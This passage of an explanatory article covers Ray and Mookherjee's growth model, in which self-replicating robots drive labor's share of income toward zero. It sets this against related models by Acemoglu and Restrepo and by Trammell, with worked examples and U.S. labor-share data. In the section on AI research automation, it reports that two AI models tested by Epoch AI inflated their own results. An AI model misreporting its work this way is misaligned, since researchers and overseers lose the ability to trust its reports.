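# "Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor" by Debraj Ray and Dilip Mookherjee, and Gene Grossman's Related Models

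## The paper, its authors and the question it asks

*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (2021) is a paper in economic theory by Debraj Ray, of New York University and the University of Warwick, and Dilip Mookherjee, of Boston University. It asks how national income divides between workers and the owners of capital if an economy keeps growing and machines could, at some price, do every human task. Ray and Mookherjee show that under certain conditions saving and investment alone, without any new inventions, push the economy toward ever more automation, and workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Wages can rise throughout, even without limit, but income from capital rises faster.

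Gene Grossman, a Princeton economist, works on closely related questions but is not an author of this paper. His papers with Elhanan Helpman, Ezra Oberfield and Thomas Sampson use a different mechanism and reach a different result. In them, people's choices about schooling can keep the division of income steady while capital becomes cheaper and better.

### The labor share and the elasticity of substitution

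The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, and in these models the rest is the capital share. Both terms sort income by its source, not by who receives it, so a nurse with a pension fund has income of both kinds. Ray and Mookherjee are careful not to equate a falling labor share with growing inequality between people, which also depends on who owns the capital.

The official U.S. series covers the nonfarm business sector, which is about 76 percent of the economy and excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labor share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure is preliminary, with a revision due on December 8. In an earlier account, the Bureau reported that the share held at about 62 percent from 1950 to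 2001 and then fell.

Part of that fall comes from the way the share is measured. Statisticians cannot observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so they assume that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. According to the same account, which ran to 2016, this method accounted for at least a third of the measured drop, and possibly half. The rest was real, and the decline has continued since. The index for the same series in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies a share of about 56.5 percent in 2017.

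A constant labor share used to be one of the standard facts of growth economics, known as the Kaldor facts after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, and theorists built models to reproduce it. These models produce balanced growth, in which output, consumption and capital grow at constant rates and the labor and capital shares stay constant and positive. The first version of Ray and Mookherjee's paper, *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor* (2020), opens with evidence against a constant share and argues that the benchmark model, "with balanced growth at its core, needs re-examination".

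In the simplest models, whether more capital raises or lowers the labor share depends only on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when their relative price changes. If the wage rises by 1 percent relative to the rental price of capital, and firms respond by using 2 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2.

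Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40, and capital per worker then doubles. Firms will use all the new capital only if it becomes cheaper relative to labor. The harder it is to substitute one for the other, the further the relative price of capital has to fall.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rental price of capital relative to the wage, after the doubling | Capital income for every 60 of wages | Labor share |
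|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% of its old level | 20 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% of its old level | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 71% of its old level | 57 | 51% |

If capital per worker doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, each unit of capital earns a quarter of what it did relative to the wage, so capital income halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return to capital falls proportionally less than the quantity rises, so capital income rises relative to wages. If capital per worker grows by a factor x and the elasticity is a constant σ, the ratio of capital income to labor income changes by a factor of x^(1 − 1/σ). When σ is one, the exponent is zero and the ratio doesn't change. Economists call this case Cobb–Douglas, after a standard production function. In *Functional Inequality*, lecture slides for a course at Warwick, Ray describes it as the dividing line.

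### The puzzle

Repeating the doubling in the first row of the table raises the labor share from 60 percent to 75, then 86, then 92. Workers end up with nearly all the income because labor is the scarce input and capital is of little use without it. By this arithmetic, labor's share should keep rising as an economy accumulates capital if capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other.

Actual economies belong in that first row, according to the evidence Ray and Mookherjee rely on. They cite a study of industries over time by Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick (2014), which found that most industries substitute capital for labor only with difficulty, with an elasticity below one. Yet the labor share has been falling in many countries, and other research they cite links much of the fall to cheaper capital goods. Replacing workers with cheaper capital would lower the labor share only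 if the elasticity were above one. How, then, could capital accumulation by itself destroy the labor share if most industries have an elasticity below one?

The first version briefly considers other explanations for the decline. Competition from cheap imports might account for the fall in rich countries, but that makes similar declines in China and India puzzling. Growing market concentration and weaker unions may be consequences of automation as much as causes of the decline. Technical progress could favor machines over people, but Ray asks in his slides why it must. These objections are reasons to look further, but they hardly refute the other explanations, which the authors do not test against data. The published paper is milder about one of them, allowing that rising markups (the margin of prices over costs) may contribute to the decline.

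Ray and Mookherjee begin their own answer by dividing what the table calls "capital" into machine capital and robot services. Machine capital is equipment that works alongside the tasks needed to make a good, as an oven does in a bakery. Robot services are a produced input, physical or digital, that can replace a person in a task. A low elasticity means that adding ovens without adding baking work yields very little extra bread, but either people or robots can do that work. As wages rise relative to the price of robot services, firms can keep the ratio of ovens to baking work roughly constant while shifting the work from people to robots.

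In data for the whole economy, capital would then appear to replace labor quite easily. The September 2020 version of Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* describes this as an aggregation result. The economy behaves as if its elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeded one, although the elasticity may be below one in each sector. The argument requires robot services to stay cheap while wages rise. Ray and Mookherjee ensure this with what they call the self-replication condition, which requires that machine capital and robot services alone can produce more robot services at a finite cost.

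### Many machines, one body

The paper's explanation for why wages should rise relative to the price of machines starts from an observation about ownership. A person with savings can own more and more machines, or claims on them, but has only one body to work with. The first version illustrates this with a bank manager, who cannot turn one manager's labor into that of two, three or four. An employer can hire a thousand managers, but then a thousand people collect the wages. Across a whole economy, capital per head can grow without limit, while the number of workers per head cannot.

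This sounds too obvious to be controversial, but it cuts against a long tradition. An influential 1992 paper by Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil treats physical capital and human capital (the skills that people acquire) as twins. In the simplified form that Ray puts on his slides, the two grow according to

k̇ = s_k·y − (n + δ)k

ḣ = s_h·y − (n + δ)h

where k is physical capital per worker, h is human capital per worker and y is output per worker. The dots stand for change over time, s_k and s_h are the fractions of output invested in each kind of capital, n is population growth and δ is the rate at which both kinds wear out. Except for the letters the two lines are identical. Skill can therefore keep pace with machinery forever, and balanced growth follows without much trouble.

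Ray then asks in his slides what the second equation means. In models of this type, h counts "efficiency units", so a worker with twice as much h supplies the labor of two workers, and each unit earns the same rate. Ray and Mookherjee think this misdescribes most education. Someone who trains to move from the shop floor into management enters a different occupation rather than supplying more shop-floor labor. Her pay then depends on how many others have made the same move and on the demand for what managers help produce. People in the model can keep acquiring skills indefinitely and use them to move into jobs that robots do badly, but the market sets the wages for those jobs, so the return on acquiring the skills can disappear.

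Ray and Mookherjee accept, within limits, that skill also grows within occupations, and that a surgeon in her tenth year may do the work of two beginners. Their first version says only that a person cannot scale up her labor "after a point", and the published paper lets workers add skill within one occupation with no ceiling, as long as each further step eventually becomes very costly. Their argument cannot allow people to multiply skill forever at a constant cost, as they can multiply savings, because the labor share could then stay positive. The disagreement with the older tradition is therefore about how fast the returns to learning diminish, which is partly an empirical question, and the paper offers no measurements of it.

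The asymmetry alone is not enough to lower labor's share. It makes people scarce relative to machines, and in the table above, scarcity raised labor's share when the elasticity was low. Scarcity can lower that share only if robot services can replace the scarce workers and do not become more expensive as wages rise.

### From working paper to journal

The project began in the autumn of 2017, when Mookherjee was visiting New York University. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, published the first version on January 7, 2020 as discussion paper DP14286. Its American counterpart, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), issued it the same month as working paper 26658. Boston University released a revision in June.

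The September 2020 version was for an NBER conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, held on Zoom on September 24 and 25. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker organized it. Ray and Mookherjee had half an hour on the second day. The program included time for authors to meet their discussants but did not name the discussants. The *Review of Economic Dynamics* received the manuscript on May 14, 2021 and a revised version on September 15, and published it in volume 46 (2022), pages 1–26.

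Library catalogs disagree about whether Ray or Mookherjee comes first, but the order doesn't matter. Economists usually list coauthors alphabetically, which favors people with names early in the alphabet. Ray and Mookherjee drew lots instead, as shown by the circled "r" between their names on the title page. Ray had proposed this convention in a 2018 article with the economist Arthur Robson.

The abstract changed more than the title. In January 2020 it read as if ongoing accumulation and the asymmetry between people and machines were enough to make the labor share disappear. The body of that version listed further ingredients, including an early form of the self-replication condition, then called the "singularity condition". The term "self-replication" appeared in the abstract in June 2020. By May 2021 the abstract listed five conditions: the asymmetry, the technical possibility of automation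 in every sector, self-replication, spending that does not shift toward goods made by people as incomes grow, and some households patient enough to keep saving.

The first ingredient in that list changed from growth to patience, which matters for the argument. In the January 2020 version, growth meant the steady accumulation of capital per person and was itself one of the conditions. By the September version, it was a result of them. The wording of the published abstract is also a little more cautious than that of the May 2021 one. It refers to a "declining labor share of income in the long run" rather than a labor share converging to zero, although the theorem in the published paper still has the share going to zero.

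The paper has had a modest reception so far. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed nine citations of the journal article as of November 30, 2025. It lists the working papers separately, with eight citations for the Boston University version as of April 2026 and six for the NBER version as of August 2025. These counts may overlap, so adding them could count some citations twice. There is little record of how later authors have used the paper.

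Ray teaches the result at Warwick as the "Fourth Fundamental Law of Capitalism", a play on the laws that Thomas Piketty proposed in his book on capital and inequality. On his slide he adds, "A fundamental law? You can't be serious." He concedes that the law cannot be tested as it stands, though stronger versions can, and offers it as a device for organizing thought. Labor's share can tend to zero as time runs to infinity and still do almost anything in the meantime, so the theorem is compatible with the American figure of 53 percent and would also have been compatible with 70 percent.

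## How machines that build machines drive the labor share toward zero

The economy in Ray and Mookherjee's model makes an unlimited number of consumer goods, along with the machine capital, robot services and education that firms and workers need. Every sector combines machine capital with one or more tasks, which people, robots or both perform. A sector produces nothing if it lacks either machine capital or task work. Doubling all the inputs doubles output. The model places almost no other restrictions on technology, so machine capital may replace task work easily in one sector and hardly at all in another.

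Production methods never change, but saving adds to the stock of machine capital and wear reduces it. A mechanical arm on a factory floor also counts as machine capital, but it belongs to the robot sector, which sells the arm's services to other firms. People are the only input that nobody can produce, though they can pay for education and change occupation.

In this economy, enough robot services can do any task without people, but whether a firm uses them depends on prices. If a burger chain still employs cooks, Ray and Mookherjee would say that wages are too low to make a burger robot worthwhile. They write that "the technology is already upon us", but they support this with a quotation from a 2016 essay by Scott Santens, which is weak evidence for a claim about every job. The model requires only a weaker assumption, which allows robots to be terrible at a task and allows for tasks where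 it pays to keep a few people on at any wage.

### The self-replication condition

The self-replication condition keeps robot services cheap while wages rise. Even if machine capital were free, making a unit of robot services without people would use up some robot services, because the robot sector has tasks of its own. Self-replication holds if that amount is less than one unit, just as corn is worth planting only if the harvest exceeds the seed.

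Ray and Mookherjee also give the condition for a robot sector with a single task and a constant elasticity of substitution σ between machine capital and task work. Set the price of robot services to 1 for the moment. A unit then costs

c = [α^σ · η^(1−σ) + (1−α)^σ · ν^(σ−1)]^(1/(1−σ))

where η is the rental price of machine capital, α is the weight of machine capital in production, and ν is the amount of task work that one unit of robot services performs. Now let η fall to zero. If σ is 1 or more, the cost falls to zero as well, since firms can use so much free machinery that they need hardly any task work. If σ is below 1, only the term for machinery disappears, and the cost settles at (1−α)^(σ/(1−σ)) divided by ν. Self-replication requires a cost below 1, so it holds if

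σ ≥ 1, or σ < 1 and ν > (1−α)^(σ/(1−σ)).

If α is 0.5, ν must exceed about 0.06 when σ is 0.8, 0.5 when σ is 0.5, and 0.93 when σ is 0.1. The threshold rises as machinery becomes a worse substitute for task work, but it never exceeds 1. The condition doesn't depend on human productivity. Even if people were a hundred times better than robots at building robots, it would still hold as long as robots working without people produce more robot services than they use.

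Proposition 1 in the paper derives a ceiling on the price of robot services from this condition. From here on, the model measures all prices against the rental price of machine capital, so that rental price is always 1. Let p be the price of robot services. A firm in the robot sector can always give its tasks to robots, so it never pays more than p/ν for a unit of task work, and competition keeps p from exceeding the cost of making robots that way. In the paper's worked example σ and α are both one half, which makes that cost ½(1 + √(p/ν))². Take ν = 2. If robot services sold for 8, a firm could buy some at that price, rent machines and make more robot services for 4.5 a unit. At a price of 4.5 it could make them for about 3.1. The undercutting stops where price equals cost:

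p = ½(1 + √(p/2))², which gives p = 2.

Wages do not enter this calculation, so however expensive people become, robot services never cost more than 2.

### A worked example

In this example, one sector makes the only consumer good and another makes machine capital. Both use a Cobb–Douglas technology in which half of revenue goes to machine capital and half to task work. A person does one unit of any task and a unit of robot services does two, so no firm will pay a person more than 2/2 = 1. Everyone is a worker, and K is machine capital per person.

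While K is below 1, firms use no robots. Workers and owners of capital each receive half of income, so the wage equals K and rises as people save. When K reaches 1, so does the wage, and robots cost the same as workers. From then on, firms use robots for any additional task work. Income per head is K + 1, of which workers receive 1, so the labor share is 1/(1 + K).

| Machine capital per head (K) | Wage | Income per head | Labor share |
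|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Workers in the last row have the same jobs and wage as those in the second row. All the additional income goes to owners of machine capital, including the machine capital that produces robot services.

If ν is ½ or less, firms never buy robots, and the labor share stays at 50 percent. Robots built by people at a wage w cost ½(1 + √w)² per unit of services. With ν at ½, replacing one worker takes two units, which together cost (1 + √w)², more than w at any wage.

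### Why saving never stops

The table assumes that capital keeps growing. In a standard growth model without technical progress, capital eventually stops growing because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it and earns less, until further saving isn't worth the sacrifice. Robots remove that limit if they are cheap enough, since savers can always add robots to go with the machines.

The patience condition states how cheap they must be. A household that buys a unit of machine capital at price p_k collects a rent of 1 and still has a fraction 1 − δ of the machine in the next period, where δ is the rate of wear. If β is the weight that the household gives to the next period relative to this one, saving stays worthwhile forever when

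β · [(1 − δ) + 1/p_k] > 1

with p_k at the highest price that machine capital can reach when robots do the tasks. In the example, machine capital costs 2√q to make, where q is the price of task work. (The published paper prints √q, a slip that does not affect the argument.) With ν = 2, q is at most 1 and p_k at most 2. If β is 0.96 and δ is 0.1, the left side is 0.96 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 1.344, so the condition holds comfortably. Once robots are in use, consumption grows by 34 percent per period, far faster than in any actual economy, but the authors did not choose the example for realism.

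Even if robots can reproduce themselves, households may not save enough. When ν is 0.6, robots can still reproduce themselves, but at such a high cost that p_k could rise to about 21, which lowers the left side to 0.91. An economy that starts poor would then stop accumulating at about 12.5 units of machine capital per head, and its wage would never reach the level of about 110 at which robots become worth using. With these values of β and δ, robots take over only if ν exceeds about 0.82.

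Theorem 1 generalizes the example to any number of goods and occupations. The first part shows that income per head grows without bound if self-replication and the patience condition both hold. Only one group of households has to be patient enough. These households keep postponing consumption because the return on saving never falls below a fixed floor, and borrowing limits prevent everyone else from taking on debts that would offset this group's wealth. Changes in the price of machines complicate the proof because a household might sell machines if it expects their price to fall. Ray and Mookherjee therefore track the return over many periods, so that temporary gains and losses cancel out.

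In the second part, every sector that keeps growing becomes almost fully automated. Such a sector needs more and more task work, because adding machine capital alone would drive the price of task work above the cost of robots. The number of people is fixed, so robots must do the additional work. Their share of the sector's spending on tasks therefore approaches 100 percent, though people may still work there.

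The third part of the theorem shows that the labor share of the whole economy goes to zero under asymptotic homotheticity, the assumption that the shares of spending on different goods settle down as people become very rich. The assumption matters because the list of goods is endless, so there may always be some sector that robots have barely entered, and workers could keep retraining and moving there. Under the assumption, too little is spent in such sectors to keep the labor share above zero.

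Once K passes 1 in the example, each additional unit of machine capital raises output by the same amount. Economists call this an "Ak" model, after the formula for output, and Ray and Mookherjee expect some readers to object that their model is "just" another one. They answer that an Ak economy can have any labor share between zero and one, depending on its internal structure, so their argument depends on the model's sectors and occupations. In the September 2020 draft, they compare self-replication to a singularity but distinguish it from the kind in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

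### Wages when the share vanishes

The wage stops at 1 in the example, but in other economies wages can grow without limit. Proposition 2 gives the conditions for each outcome, assuming that people keep buying some of every good and that the cost of retraining for a new occupation is bounded. Let θ be the productivity of an additional unit of robot services in an occupation relative to that of an additional person, once people do almost none of the work. If θ stays above the same positive number in every occupation outside education, all wages have a ceiling. In the example, θ is 2 and the ceiling is the robot price divided by θ, or 1. If θ is zero in one of these occupations, or approaches zero along a series of them, every wage grows without limit.

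Suppose we change the example so that h people and r units of robot services together do h + 2r + √(hr) units of task work instead of h + 2r. The new term makes each person extremely valuable when there are few people and many robots, as supervisors might be in a large automated plant. Once capital is plentiful, wages grow roughly with the square root of K, while income grows with K. A hundredfold rise in capital then raises the wage about tenfold and cuts the labor share to about a tenth of what it was.

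Ray and Mookherjee stress the hopeful case, in which automation drives wages up, but workers do much worse in the original example. With ν = 2, the wage never buys more than half a unit of the consumer good. If robots were useless, the same economy would stop growing at about 12.5 units of machine capital per head, and the wage would buy about 1.8 units of the good. People who live on wages alone therefore end up with less than a third of what they would have earned without robots, even though the economy grows forever.

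Proposition 3 shows that, under certain assumptions, the labor share can vanish only if the self-replication condition holds. Suppose it fails and only people can do the robot sector's tasks. Suppose also that the technology for making robots is fairly well-behaved, and that task work always keeps some minimum share of costs, as it does when the elasticity of substitution is below one. The labor share then stays above some positive number forever. Firms may still use robots, but making them takes people, so part of what firms pay for robots ends up as wages. As labor becomes scarcer, robots become more expensive too.

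### Do machines already build machines?

To suggest that self-replication is more than hypothetical, Ray and Mookherjee quote a November 2017 *New York Times* article about AutoML, a Google project in which a machine-learning algorithm learned to build other machine-learning algorithms. But the article says only that such technology may "partly" take people out of building AI systems, while the self-replication condition requires that production be possible with no people at all.

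AI has since taken on much more of this work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, a leading developer. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI does worse when it has to carry out a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6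 Sol's method was the better of the two, with 15 percent of the human method's gain, and both models inflated their results. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

All of this evidence, including AutoML, concerns making machines better, whereas self-replication means making more of the same machines. Copying a finished AI model takes almost no work, but running the copy takes chips, electricity and a building to house them. Whether digital robot services meet the condition therefore depends on whether machines could make and maintain all of that without people. The condition is stricter for a vanishing labor share than for growth. In a footnote, Ray and Mookherjee explain that if robots come in different types, growth requires self-replication only for the robots used, directly or indirectly, to make one essential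 kind of capital good. For the labor share to vanish, every type of robot has to meet the condition.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), is also organized around the distinction between machines that replicate and machines that improve themselves. They conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate, would raise growth dramatically and push the labor share toward zero. Automating research alone would probably leave labor with a positive share, although it could bring full automation sooner. In that case, they note, growth in the very long run still needs more "hands to build these chips". The survey draws on Ray and Mookherjee's paper among many others, so its agreement with them is not wholly independent.

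Trammell and Korinek also report little sign so far of growth driven by machines building machines in the supply chains for robotics and computer equipment. This is only weak evidence against the condition, which requires only that such production be possible at some finite cost. In the worked example, an economy with K at 0.9 satisfies the condition but contains no robots, so data from before the takeover could look ordinary.

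Natural resources are a more serious omission. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, labor is the only input that nobody can produce. Trammell and Korinek analyze full automation with a fixed supply of land. In that case saving alone can't keep income growing forever, but with technical progress income still grows and the labor share still goes to zero. They think such limits are a long way off, since natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income.

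They also describe an economy in which machines replicate freely but labor keeps its share. Machines make all the machines, but consumer goods always require human labor, which combines with capital in a Cobb–Douglas production function. Capital and consumption then grow without limit, while workers receive a constant fraction of consumer spending. Trammell and Korinek treat this as an edge case because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. It also requires work that robots cannot do alone, which Ray and Mookherjee's main theorem excludes by assumption.

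## Demand for human work and the creation of new tasks

In Ray and Mookherjee's Theorem 1, the labor share falls even if workers move to sectors that barely use robots. This result depends on asymptotic homotheticity, an assumption about what people buy as they grow rich.

### When spending runs ahead of automation

Suppose that very rich people divide their spending among an endless series of goods, with half going to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. The first ten goods then account for 99.9 percent of spending. Once robots do nearly all the work in those ten sectors, workers can earn at most about 0.1 percent of spending from all the others, however many there are. Under asymptotic homotheticity, spending shares converge as people get richer, so a limited number of goods accounts for nearly all spending. Automation eventually reaches every one of these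 goods, so workers cannot preserve their share of income by moving to goods that are not yet automated.

Ray and Mookherjee also give a counterexample without the assumption. People buy more kinds of goods as they grow richer and always spread their spending evenly over the n goods they buy. Robots have taken over the first √n goods, where labor earns nothing. In each of the others, labor earns a fraction a of revenue. The labor share is then

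a · (n − √n)/n = a(1 − 1/√n).

| Goods that people buy (n) | Goods that robots have taken over | Labor share if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 100 | 10 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 49.5% |

Robots eventually take over the production of each good, yet the labor share rises toward *a*. For example, robots take over the 50th good when people buy about 2,500 goods, and by then it receives only 1/2,500 of spending.

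Ray and Mookherjee doubt that an actual economy could sustain this. The sectors that resist automation need ever more revenue, and their prices will generally have to rise without bound because the number of people is limited. Customers would have to keep shifting their spending toward these increasingly expensive goods. Labor's share vanishes even if customers don't turn away from such goods, provided that their spending is unrelated to how far automation has gone in each sector, a condition Ray and Mookherjee call "preference neutrality".

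In their footnotes, however, Ray and Mookherjee cite work by Joachim Hubmer (2018) and by Nir Jaimovich and colleagues (2019), which found that people with higher incomes spend a larger share of their money on labor-intensive goods. Governments can shift spending in the same direction. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which public services use more labor than the private sector does, so the economy's labor share rises when a larger part of spending goes to them. In the long run, the labor share depends on whether such shifts can keep pace with automation, and in the United States it has fallen despite them.

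### Work that robots cannot do alone

In the counterexample, robots can eventually do every job. Ray and Mookherjee also consider protected sectors, whose tasks robots can never do alone. They suggest live music and handmade pottery as examples, because the customer is partly paying for a human performer or potter. They are unsure how much human work would remain even in these sectors, since one concert can reach an ever larger audience and a potter's part in making a pot could become very small.

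Proposition 5 keeps self-replication and the patience condition but allows some consumer goods to be protected. Robots must still be able to do all the work of making machine capital, robot services and education, so growth continues as before. If the shares of spending on all goods converge, labor's long-run share of income cannot exceed the share of spending on protected sectors. For example, if people eventually spend 20 percent of their budgets on protected goods, workers will receive at most 20 percent of income. They will receive less if producing those goods also requires capital, such as the halls and amplifiers musicians use.

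Whether labor keeps a share of income depends on how customers respond to prices. As wages rise relative to the price of robot services, protected goods keep getting more expensive relative to other goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied it in services such as live performance. If a tenfold rise in price makes customers buy less than a tenth as much, they spend less on the good in total. Ray and Mookherjee call demand elastic if the share of spending on protected goods goes to zero as their prices rise without limit. In that case the labor share also goes to zero.

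Ray and Mookherjee omit a formal proof of Proposition 5, and one part of it looks too strong. They state that robots' share of spending on a task approaches 100 percent even in protected sectors that keep growing, but the lemma behind this applies only if robots can do the task alone. If people and robots combine in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, people receive half the spending on the task at any wage. The ceiling on the labor share does not depend on this part of the proposition.

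### Is human work a luxury?

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, gives an example in which demand is anything but elastic. People consume what capital produces, K, and what human workers provide in person, L. Their utility is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Capital can give these people up to 10 units of utility and labor only 1, so they could live well without any labor. But prices depend on the value of one more unit, which for capital's products is 10e^(−K). Once K is large, doubling it cuts that value by far more than half, so total spending on capital's products falls. If L stays at 1 while K grows, labor's share of spending is e^(−1)/(e^(−1) + 10K·e^(−K)).

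| K | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

The example satisfies asymptotic homotheticity, even though labor is a luxury in it. At the prices that hold when K is 5, someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work, but the share of spending that goes to labor approaches about five sixths as a budget grows without limit. The example does violate the assumption that robots can do every task, since no amount of capital can supply L. It also violates the elastic demand condition in Proposition 5, because people spend a larger share on human work as its relative price rises. The proposition still holds, but its ceiling on the labor share is now 100 percent.

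Trammell still expects the labor share to fall toward zero, partly because natural beaches, historical artifacts and uncrowded flight paths will also stay scarce, and their owners will compete with workers for the same spending. None of these takes a large share of income today, but neither does work that people value because a human does it. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

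People may also keep wanting more of what capital produces if they use it to compete with one another. The value of an army's drones depends on how many the enemy has. If both sides double their stock, both may still want more, so the share of income that goes to military spending can hold steady or even rise. But in a lawsuit, hiring more lawyers may make little difference once both sides have spent enough, so the share of income that goes to legal services could fall.

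Trammell's argument about time weakens the example more, because it lowers the value of human work directly. A concert takes up an evening. If machines offer much better ways to spend that evening, people may turn down the concert even when it is free. Trammell illustrates this by changing the utility function to (1 − L)·N(1 − e^(−K)) + L, where L is now the fraction of time a person spends on human-made experiences and N is the quality of what machines provide. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, the best choice of L is zero.

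Finally, capital can be used to invent new products, so people may never have enough of what it makes. Trammell compares human work to original Coca-Cola, which fell from over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today as other drinks multiplied. He also cites later work by Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans still favored labor-intensive goods but that new uses for capital outweighed this preference. The soda analogy is weaker than Hubmer's finding because Coke's rivals quench the same thirst, while someone who wants to watch a person play chess may not accept a stronger program as a substitute. Trammell grants that human identity might hold its value in this way, but adds that a few star entertainers could then earn most of the labor share, which would do little for typical workers.

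### New tasks at the top

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), demand for human work can last even though machines can eventually take over each task, because new tasks keep appearing that only people can do at first.

Producing a single final good requires a range of tasks, numbered from N − 1 to N in order of complexity. People can do all of them, and their advantage over machines is greatest in the most complex. Machines can do the tasks up to a threshold I, and firms use machines for those tasks if they cost less than workers. Research can raise I, which lets machines take over existing tasks. It can also raise N, which adds a more complex task and removes the simplest one, so the range always has length 1.

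In the simplest version, with a Cobb–Douglas technology and people equally productive in every task, the labor share is N − I, the fraction of tasks that people do. If N is 10 and I is 9.4, tasks run from 9 to 10, machines do those from 9 to 9.4, and workers receive 60 percent of income. If automation raises I to 9.6, the labor share drops to 40 percent. If research then raises N to 10.2, tasks run from 9.2 to 10.2, machines again do 40 percent of them, and the labor share returns to 60 percent. Growth is balanced if N and I keep rising at the same rate. In the full model, each new task also makes people more productive, so wages grow while the labor share stays constant.

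In the model, N and I can rise at the same rate because a fixed number of scientists choose the research that pays best. Automating a task pays well if workers are expensive in that task compared with machines. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, it reaches tasks in which people have a greater advantage, so replacing them saves less and scientists move toward creating new tasks. But automation also raises wages in the long run, which makes new tasks less profitable too, so the economy returns to balance only if the profit from automation falls by more. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that it does if scientists are productive enough at automation relative to creating tasks. A temporary burst of automation then has no lasting effect on the labor share, but if automation becomes permanently easier, the labor share settles at a lower level.

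If households are patient enough, the economy can instead automate everything. Their saving makes capital so cheap relative to labor that doing a new task with people would cost more than doing an old one with machines, so no one has a reason to create new tasks. Output is then proportional to capital, and the labor share is zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the "horse equilibrium", after the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers to the horses that engines replaced. Patience also drives growth in Ray and Mookherjee's Theorem 1, so the two models are closer than their main conclusions suggest.

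The case for new tasks rests largely on history. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about 60 percent of the roughly 50 million American jobs added between 1980 and 2015 were associated with faster growth in occupations with many new job titles. Acemoglu told Fortune (2019) that automation and new tasks were "almost identical" in size over the four decades after World War II. There is also good evidence that automation takes work away. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, reports that most studies of individual firms find a lower labor share at firms that adopt it. We cannot infer from this evidence who will do the new tasks of the future. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) illustrates how much this could matter with a simulation in which the labor share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 percent if they fully offset automation.

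### Research without a built-in bias

Ray and Mookherjee call the task model "genuinely insightful" but object that it assumes a bias toward people. New tasks might suit robots from the start, and research might also let people take back old tasks or make machine capital more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply, in effect, that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and complex work. That describes the past well, but it is less obvious that people will have this advantage over machines that can learn.

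Ray and Mookherjee then build a version of their model in which research can raise the productivity of machine capital, robots or people. An inventor chooses the size of the improvement, up to a common ceiling, and a given percentage improvement costs the same for all three. The inventor collects license fees for one period, after which everyone can use the improvement for free. A 1 percent improvement is worth 1 percent of what firms spend on the input, so inventors have more incentive to improve inputs on which firms spend more. If firms spend 500 on machine capital and 100 on people, a 1 percent improvement earns the inventor 5 for machine capital and 1 for people.

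As machine capital accumulates without limit, so does spending on it, and research on machine capital eventually reaches its maximum rate. Research on people can at most match that rate, so people's productivity cannot keep rising relative to that of machines, while the number of machines per person grows forever. The self-replication condition again ties the price of robots to that of machine capital, which keeps the wage below a fixed multiple of the rent on one machine. Because the number of machines earning that rent keeps growing, the labor share goes to zero (Theorem 2). Real wages nevertheless keep rising, because better machines make goods cheaper.

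The theorem shows that labor's share can vanish even if inventors are just as able to improve people as machines. It does not directly cover an endless supply of new human tasks, because it assumes a finite list of consumer goods. A finite list limits how much better people can be than robots in any job, and the ceiling on wages depends on that limit. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people's advantage grows without limit as new tasks appear. Ray and Mookherjee suggest that their model could also be read as allowing new goods, but acknowledge in a footnote that the pattern of demand would matter again with infinitely many sectors and no such limit. They also assume that capital keeps accumulating, which Theorem 1 derives from patience. With technical progress, this accumulation requires even more patient households, because the price of machines tends to fall relative to incomes.

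The two papers also differ on what attracts research. In Theorem 2, research responds to total spending on an input, so research on machines becomes more profitable as machines become more numerous. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, it responds to the gap between the cost of labor and the cost of capital in a task. They attribute this partly to their patent rules, which require an inventor to compensate the owner of the technology that the invention replaces. Those rules reduce the advantage of a large market, which could otherwise pull research toward machines.

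### How fast is slow enough?

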